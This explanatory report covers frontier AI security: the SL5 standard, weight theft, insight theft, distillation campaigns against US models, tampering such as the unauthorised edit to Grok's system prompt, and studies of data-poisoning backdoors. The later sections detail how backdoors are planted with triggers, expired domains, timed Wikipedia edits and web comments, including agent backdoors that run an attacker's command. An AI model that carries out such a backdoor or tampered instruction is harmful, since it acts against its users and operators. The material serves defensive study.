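In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unattainable because some of the necessary products did not exist. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to make it attainable. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The task force wants frontier developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

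The design starts with a network that has no outside connection. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only software that the developer has tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that stealing the weights would take too long to be worthwhile. The draft explains how to set this limit but gives no number, because the right figure depends on the size of the model and the attacker it is meant to stop. Anything too large to send under the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Nobody may be alone in areas where staff handle protected information.

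Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may make it infeasible to spread training over several sites, because the sites must constantly exchange large amounts of data. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its own employees well enough to keep out spies, or would need the government's help.

The defence against an intruder inside a running server is to keep the weights encrypted until they are inside the AI chip. Only the chip would be able to decrypt them, and it would encrypt any data again before the host computer could read it. The chip would also have to resist physical tampering and refuse to run unauthorised code. According to the draft, current products don't meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs generally aren't built to withstand an attacker with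 physical access to the hardware. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations into one that leaks data.

Experts rate such hardware highly. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security needs most. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first, which suggests that the participants did not expect engineering alone to stop a determined state. Several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells AI security services, but this conflict of interest is more relevant to the proposals for testing and auditing than to those for chips.

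Timing may be the weakest part of the plan. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer whose models are close to automating AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If both forecasts are right, the models that most need SL5 could arrive before SL5 is ready. New chip designs take years, so a developer that waits for clear evidence of danger will be too late to influence the designs.

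### Known leaks and the lack of confirmed thefts

As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But by RAND's count, a leading model had leaked beyond recovery once, or perhaps twice, by 2024. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, after the company had shared it with outside researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4 in performance, and blamed an employee of an early customer. Both models leaked through someone the developer had already given a copy.

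The closest thing to a theft since then is an intrusion at Fireworks AI, an American company that holds models and data for its customers. According to 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險*, the company discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Its first statement reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October the attackers got into its development machines through a security incident at a cloud supplier. In November the company confirmed that they had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. Incomplete weights are usually of little use, and the report does not suggest that any came from a frontier model. It links the attack to criminals who resell access to AI models, so the weights may not have been their target.

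Other incidents at AI companies did not involve copying the weights. The International AI Safety Report mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. The forum members who gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 used it, but there is no public report that they took the weights.

This record is stronger evidence about some attackers than others. Criminals tend to make their thefts known because they want to sell what they have or extort money from its owner, and a hobbyist would probably boast. If either had taken a frontier model's weights, some trace would most likely have surfaced. None has, which is fair evidence that they have seldom or never succeeded, or have found easier ways to make money.

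The public record is poor evidence of whether intelligence agencies have stolen frontier model weights, because it would probably look much the same whether they had stolen none or several sets. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing. A state could then run the stolen model in its own data centre for years without showing it to anybody. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. A victim that does find out may choose to keep quiet, or its government may ask it to.

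### What is known of developers' security

Outsiders can seldom check whether AI developers keep their security commitments. According to the International AI Safety Report, some developers have committed to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment on security. The report warns that current security levels may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

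Anthropic has been among the more specific companies about weight security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, under which the company aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. The standard covers criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not a state that designs a new attack specifically for this target. This is roughly SL3 in RAND's terms. Anthropic wrote that it expected to need a higher standard that would hold against states, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically. The evaluators complained that the company gave only a vague estimate of the resources it would devote to containment and set no measurable threshold.

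The best-defended developers seem to claim something like SL3, some may have parts of SL4, and probably nobody has SL5. A task force exists to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, which suggests that nobody has it yet. A published standard is only a statement of intent. RAND's levels depend on how well a company carries out dozens of measures, including routine ones like prompt software updates, and a single forgotten copy of the weights can make the rest ineffective.

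### Stolen ideas

Even if a developer guards its weights perfectly, someone could still steal the knowledge of how to make them. In a study for RAND published on 20 July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same method to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are very valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

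Stolen weights are useful at once, but newer models will overtake the stolen one. A stolen technique is useful only to a thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but such a thief can use it in one generation of models after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training with human feedback, which made language models much easier to use. A rival that had learned the method before its publication could have improved every model it went on to train.

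Ideas are harder to protect than weights because they are smaller and spread more widely. Limiting outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day does not protect a secret that is only a few lines of code. The same idea may be in a program, a slide, a chat message and the memories of 30 people. A developer can keep weights on a handful of servers and off every laptop, but researchers cannot work without discussing their methods. Even a valuable idea can be easy to leak, and the attention mechanism behind today's language models is compact enough to be revealed in an overheard phone call.

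The study lists 44 routes in the same nine categories. Six are new: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from within it, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing out secrets in conversation, former employees taking their knowledge to a new job, and poisoning training data so that a model gathers insights and passes them on. Experts rated several of the 44 as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and deceptive messages to staff, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

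Five "insight security levels" match the five classes of attacker and are organised mainly around compartments. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third adds formal compartments, a ban on personal devices for AI research, and software that monitors employees for unusual behaviour. The fourth separates compartments by encryption and adds soundproof rooms, limits on foreign travel, and false information planted to identify a leaker. At the fifth, nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments, all work on protected insights takes place at approved sites, and researchers might have to live there.

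Such measures can harm the research they protect, since researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different fields, and compartments keep those ideas apart. Many good researchers would also refuse to live under the fifth level's rules. The experts mostly agreed that strong security was necessary against states and that it was costly, but they disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost in a particular organisation. Those with a background in intelligence generally thought shielded and soundproof rooms were essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

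The choice also depends on a technique's age. Some techniques give an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover them independently, and the burden of keeping those strictly secret would outweigh the benefit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second, if it judges the weights to be the likelier target. Its methods would then be exposed to the insiders and criminal gangs that the third level is meant to stop. This split also depends on the weights staying secure, because a thief could use them to work out some of the techniques used to create them.

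## Copying a model by querying it

Distillation lets a competitor acquire some of a model's abilities without breaking into the developer's network. The competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The original model is called the teacher, and the competitor's model is called the student.

### How distillation works

A developer that wants to distil a teacher goes through four steps:

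1. It chooses a skill, such as repairing faulty software, and prepares prompts that call for that skill. A program can produce thousands of variations.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher, usually through an API, and stores the answers.
3. It throws out the bad answers. It can run a piece of code to see whether it works, for example, or have another model score an essay.
4. It trains the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers, changing the student's weights so that the teacher's answers become more likely.

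Copying a model this way can take little data. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and having a second OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters found the paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

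The training step uses the same loss as ordinary language-model training. A loss is a number that measures how far a model is from the desired output, and training changes the weights to reduce it. Let x be the prompt, and let y₁ to y_T be the T tokens (words or parts of words) of the teacher's answer. At each position t, the student reads the prompt and the answer so far, and assigns a probability p to the token that the teacher wrote next. The loss is

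L = −(1/T) × the sum, from t = 1 to T, of log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is an average penalty over the teacher's tokens, and the penalty is larger when the student gave the token a lower probability. A token adds 4.6 to the sum before averaging if the student gave it a probability of 1%, 0.7 if 50%, and nothing if 100%.

Google researchers developed an earlier form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). In this form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible output, not just from the output the teacher produced. The loss is −Σ q(v) log p(v), where q(v) and p(v) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for output v. Suppose a teacher rates "car" as 60% likely and "vehicle" as 30% likely. The full list gives the student both numbers at once,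 while an ordinary answer contains only one of the words. Training on enough ordinary answers with the first loss pushes the student towards the same probabilities, but takes many more queries. This is one reason to follow the NSA's advice on minimal interfaces, which would keep these probabilities out of an API's replies.

### What a student can learn

Distillation works best for skills that are visible in a model's answers, such as formatting a request to a tool or solving a mathematical problem step by step. Distillers particularly want the steps. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, told Reuters in a report carried by MyJoyOnline that teaching a model the reasoning behind an answer is much harder than teaching it the answer.

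A teacher's answers do not pass on its architecture or the engineering that makes it cheap to run, as Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points out in defence of Chinese developers. The student also learns little about subjects that nobody asked about. It needs considerable knowledge to begin with, because a few thousand worked solutions cannot replace the trillions of words from which a large model first learns.

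Stealing the weights gives a thief the whole model at once, including abilities the thief has not thought to test. Distillation yields only an approximation of selected abilities, and the distiller needs to already have a capable model, chips for training and good engineers. Toner, who heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of its work but not steal a model wholesale. The distiller must also query the original model again whenever it improves.

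Unlike someone who has stolen the weights, a distiller has to deal with the teacher's safeguards. If the teacher refuses a question about weapons, the distiller has no answer to train on unless they find a way around the refusal. The developer can also see the requests as they arrive.

### Anthropic's report and the White House memo

Developers routinely distil their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics often distil commercial models for research. The American companies object to distillation without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms have a similar rule.

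In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of breaking that rule by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it found that the companies had used resellers that run large pools of accounts and hide where requests come from.

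The campaigns focused on coding, reasoning and tool use. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. It also had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades as rewards when training its own model by trial and error. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

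Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. No outsider has verified the counts, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. But OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns the same month.

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had written in a memo to federal agencies that actors based mainly in China were running deliberate campaigns to copy American frontier models. Defense One (2026) noted that the memo named no companies. The memo committed the government to sharing intelligence with developers, helping them build defences and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It announced no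 sanctions, and The Next Web described it as a non-binding policy statement.

The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported began the day before the memo. Freifeld (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that Anthropic told American officials Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

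### The advisory of September 2026

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published by the NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September 2026, is the American government's fullest account. The agencies wrote that six companies had extracted "billions of tokens" from versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. They wrote that the companies had done this through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

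| Company | Period | American models | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12, from all four families | Training R1 and V3, including reasoning and agent functions |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18, from all four families | Training Kimi K2 and K3, including software engineering and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT | Improving Qwen, including coding and customer service |
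| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini | Improving M2, including reasoning and coding |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT | Improving the coding and agent functions of Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude and GPT | Building its own models |

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. Their most far-reaching claim is that it forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That evidence is weak, because large, sophisticated campaigns show that a company values the data, but not how much of its finished model depends on it.

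Some of the details are also wrong or irrelevant. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are both on DeepSeek's list, but they came out in August and September 2025, so R1, which DeepSeek released that January, cannot have learned from them. Later versions of V3 could have, but that would mean the campaign lasted longer than the agencies say. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a permissive licence. These problems are a reason to treat the lists with caution, but they don't refute the main accusation, which several companies support.

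The agencies recommend three immediate actions to American developers:

- Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, with attention to signs such as new accounts that go straight to maximum use.
- Subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less to them.
- Share intelligence with other developers, cloud companies and API resellers, because a campaign may be spread across all of them.

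Anthropic's figures for Alibaba show why sharing matters. If the exchanges were spread evenly over the accounts and the 45 days, each account sent about 26 requests a day, no more than a busy programmer might. Only a comparison across thousands of accounts would reveal the campaign.

### How much capability the student gains

American companies and officials argue that these campaigns threaten national security as well as breaching contracts. They say that distillation transfers valuable capabilities but not the safeguards, and that the resulting models reach hostile militaries. If all of this is true, a rival state can use American advances for cyberattacks or surveillance without the limits that the developers imposed.

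Distillation almost certainly transfers some capability, since developers use it on their own models, but how much is disputed. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not quantify them precisely. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, telling Reuters that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. Moonshot has denied that it built Kimi K3 by distillation and credits its own innovations.

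Answers collected by querying a model can matter even when they are a tiny share of the training text, because developers use them late in training, when a small number of good examples can make a large difference. The Shanghai researchers thought 5,000 answers were worth the effort. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 1,000 tokens, they would add up to 16 billion tokens, well under 1% of the text used to train a frontier model.

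Benchmarks give some evidence against the official view. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by SCSP, an American think tank that favours stronger measures, charts the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The best Chinese model trailed the best American one by roughly 26 points in September 2023 and only 3 in January 2025, but the gap had grown to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or near the start of the campaigns that the agencies describe, and the gap widened while several of them were under way. However, earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and Chinese models might have fallen further behind without distillation, so SCSP is right that the data are not enough to separate the effect of distillation from home-grown progress.

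Toner's assessment fits this evidence best. She found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but thought it unlikely that distillation was the only or even the primary reason they keep up. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports sanctions, but acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular company. The September advisory says distillation is central, but it lists models and skills without measuring how much distillation helped.

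### What happens to the safeguards

Filters and account monitoring run on the teacher's side, so the student's developer has to build its own. A student learns to refuse if its training data contains refusals, but a distiller that wants useful answers will normally remove them. According to an excerpt in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, the April memo warned that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. "Strip" is misleading, because the student never had the teacher's safeguards and its developer has to decide whether to add any.

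Anthropic predicts that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards. This is plausible, but its report includes no tests of the accused companies' models. Anthropic also found that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. This suggests that distillers use the model they copy to add controls of their own.

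A Chinese company that trained a model entirely on its own would face the same choice about safeguards. Missing safeguards are therefore a danger of distillation only to the extent that distillation made the model more capable. The teacher model's refusals don't remove that danger, because many dangerous abilities are general. A student model that learns to find and fix software flaws from the teacher's answers to harmless requests also learns much of what it needs to exploit those flaws.

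### The path to foreign militaries

Some Chinese military researchers distil American models themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patents, many collected by the Jamestown Foundation. In one paper, researchers from a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code. They then used the summaries to train a Chinese model for use inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for a system that monitors social media.

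These cases are real but modest, since both models were far from the frontier by 2026 and the tasks were narrow. Other papers in the review describe more alarming uses, such as target recognition for drones, but Reuters does not report that any of them involved distilling an American model. A developer can also distill its own model to make it small enough to run on a drone.

Militaries can also obtain models from the companies accused of distillation. The Jamestown Foundation has documented dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters could not verify all the tenders. SCSP found documented state use of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. Anthropic told Fox News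 that it had no evidence that the Chinese government directly coordinated the three campaigns it reported in February.

The evidence that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek is fairly good, but nobody has publicly shown that any military capability came from an American model's answers by way of DeepSeek's model. Showing this may be impossible, because training mixes those answers with all the other training data. The military might also have managed nearly as well with a Chinese model made without distillation. The security argument is a reasonable warning about future models, whose hacking skills will be more valuable, but the claim that distillation has already caused harm rests mostly on inference.

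### Altered answers and honest customers

The advice to alter answers carries a risk for innocent users. Toner warned that many measures against distillation would also flag legitimate activity. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. It would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so about 92% of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. These would probably include researchers who test models, because they also send thousands of similar prompts.

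An honest customer whose account the developer blocks will notice and can complain. But a subtle change to the answers works only if the recipient doesn't notice it, so an engineer or a doctor could unknowingly rely on a worse answer. Such changes may harm distillers less than honest customers, because the advisory reports that distillers use sophisticated quality checks to detect them, and honest customers seldom have similar checks.

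Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that would make answers less useful for distillation without worsening the service for legitimate customers. Withholding the model's detailed reasoning from suspected accounts would serve that aim better than inserting errors. A developer would still do better to alter answers only for accounts that several independent signs connect to a distillation campaign, and to leave answers unaltered on subjects where a poor one could injure someone.

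### Theft, breach of contract or common practice

Few people dispute that a company using false accounts to train a competing model breaks its contract with the developer. "Theft" is harder to establish. According to the first Just Security article, it is a novel legal question whether answers collected this way count as trade secrets. Charges of unauthorised access might fit better because the accounts are fraudulent, but the United States could hardly enforce them against people in China. Export controls don't clearly apply either. Kevin Wolf, who formerly oversaw them, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an API "is not exporting the model".

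The Fudan article accuses American companies of a double standard. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two well-known academic models, were trained on the output of GPT models without anyone calling it theft. Anthropic itself agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* also notes that American developers face lawsuits over their own training data. The article's third example, that the American company Cursor built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, is weaker because Moonshot had published that model's weights for others to use.

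The charge of hypocrisy is a fair objection to anyone who claims that learning from other people's work without consent is always theft. But it does not give Moonshot or Alibaba permission to use Claude, or justify the false accounts they are accused of using. "Unauthorised copying" describes the conduct better than "theft", because the developer still has its model and the copier has only an approximation.

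China has rejected the accusations throughout. Its embassy in Washington called the April memo's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. The day after the September advisory, Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Four of the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Later that month, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

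In private, Chinese officials seem to have been a little more flexible. Reuters reported in November that, at talks in Chengdu in July, they had defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

Even a firm commitment from Beijing might not stop the copying. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, points out that the resellers also serve students, programmers and hobbyists in China who just want to use American models. Some resellers sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers as a sideline. A company can then train on an American model's answers without querying the model itself, and the American developer sees only ordinary requests, such as a student asking for help with an essay.

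## Tampering with models, data and deployed systems

Tampering is any unauthorised change to a model, its training data, its instructions or the software around it, whereas theft and distillation leave the original model unchanged. In information security, tampering is called an attack on integrity. It usually succeeds only if the victim keeps trusting the changed system. For example, the contractor who altered a dose in the hospital's leaflets would achieve nothing if the hospital noticed and switched the chatbot off.

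Tampering also requires different access from theft. A thief has to read the weights, which a developer can keep on a few guarded servers, while a tamperer has to change something the model depends on, such as its training text, much of which is on websites that anyone can edit. But an intruder who reaches the weights may be able to both copy and alter them.

### Where an attacker can make the change

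Training data is the easiest part of an AI system for a stranger to reach. A language model is first trained on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web (pretraining), and then on a smaller set of selected examples (fine-tuning). Anyone who can publish a web page can put text where a developer's software might collect it, and NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) describes two ways to make this more likely. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. Enough domains for an effective attack often cost about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of itself at known times, so an attacker can edit pages just before a snapshot, leaving volunteers no time to undo the changes. By one estimate, such edits could affect 6.5% of Wikipedia.

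Poisoned data changes what the model learns. It is hard to notice because nobody can read the whole dataset, and after training its effect is spread over billions of weights.

Anyone who can upload to a public model-sharing site can share a tampered model file there, and insiders or intruders can replace a file on a company's server. They can change the weights to alter the model's behaviour. They can also add malicious code, because some file formats allow code to run when a user loads the model. The supply chain guidance that NCSC-NZ and its partners published in March 2026 reports that malicious files were still getting past the sharing platforms' security checks in 2025. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan. An owner can detect a replaced file by comparing it with the original, but altered weights are much harder to spot without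 a trusted original.

An AI system also relies on many software libraries. Their maintainers can change them, and so can anyone who takes over a maintainer's account. An attacker can instead publish a malicious package under a nearly identical name, which users may install if they mistype the real one. Malicious code in a package usually affects the computer rather than what the model has learned. In 2024, for example, a compromised AI library installed cryptocurrency-mining malware on its users' machines. Existing security tools work better against this kind of attack than against poisoned data or weights, because scanners and code reviewers can already recognize malicious software.

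Finally, a running system has standing instructions, often called a system prompt, which the operator places before every conversation to set the model's role and limits. Other settings determine which filters are on and which tools the model may use. An employee with the right permissions, or an intruder with that employee's login, can change any of these in minutes, and the new behaviour can reach every user at once. The operator can't detect the change by checking the model file, because the weights stay the same, but might notice it in a change log. Users might also notice it in the answers.

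### The edit to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, users noticed such an edit when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on the social network X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that it did so even when a user asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

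xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it explained. In its statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, the company blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of xAI's policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes a further admission that the existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

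The company did not name the person responsible, but its remedies suggest an insider. It promised to add checks on employees' ability to modify the prompt, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that in February an xAI co-founder had already blamed a rogue employee for an unapproved edit that briefly made Grok censor sources accusing Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation.

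Users noticed the May edit because it was crude. An instruction to play down one drug's side effects only when someone asked about it could have lasted much longer. Publishing the prompts makes such an edit riskier for whoever makes it, but outsiders have to trust that the published prompts are the ones in use.

Users also can't tell from the answers whether a change was authorised. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI changed Grok's instructions in July 2025 so that the chatbot would assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Some users objected to the result, but the change was not tampering, because Grok's owner had authorised it.

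### How a backdoor gets into a model

Data poisoning changes a model's weights, which can't be read the way an edited instruction can. The supply chain guidance distinguishes three aims. Availability poisoning makes the model worse in general, which its owner will probably notice. Targeted poisoning adds a bias or degrades the model on particular subjects. Backdoor poisoning leaves the model working normally until a trigger appears.

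A backdoor forms through ordinary training, which adjusts the model to make the next token in each document more likely. If an unusual phrase is always followed by a certain kind of text, the model learns to produce that kind of text after the phrase. Clean documents do little to undo this, because they rarely contain the phrase.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be 260 million tokens. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

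The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, or 72 in total.

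Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a normal one, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. This backdoor is fairly harmless, but the researchers could measure it without fine-tuning. They used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

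The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the poisoned share was about 20 times smaller.

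Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning during fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the requests came with a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though the researchers note that the feasibility of this has been studied less.

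The study has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the fine-tuning and safety training that commercial models go through. They did not plant complex behaviour, such as harmful actions by an agent, and their largest model was far smaller than a frontier model. They also added the poisoned documents to the training data themselves. Anthropic argues that getting text into a developer's dataset was always the attacker's main difficulty, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

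### What later work found

Getting text into the data turns out to be possible but laborious. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment on a web page ends up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In a simulation, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor text:

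0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the final dataset has to try about 190,000 pages. Automated commenting makes this feasible but conspicuous. Some developers also have another model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison like that used in the 2025 study, but kept about two thirds of planted claims that favoured one company over another.

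Making an agent act harmfully seems to take much more poisoned text than making a model output gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text, then trained the models to act as agents, using clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, the backdoor survived all the later training. Given 32 attempts at each prompt containing a trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary-looking text, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters.

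With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the model produced the command for 1.4% of prompts. That is a very weak effect from ten times as many poisoned documents as in the 2025 study, although it comes from a single training run. The figure of 250 is still good evidence that a larger dataset does not protect a model, but it is not the number of documents that backdoors require in general.

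The evidence is mixed on whether backdoors survive later training. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the backdoor grew stronger with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over its rival, found that larger models kept less of the effect after clean fine-tuning. Their smallest model kept about 40%, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a clean round of training on preferred and rejected answers deactivated a backdoor from an earlier round of fine-tuning. Survival seems to depend on the planted behaviour, the trigger and the later training, and developers can't yet count on clean training to remove a backdoor.

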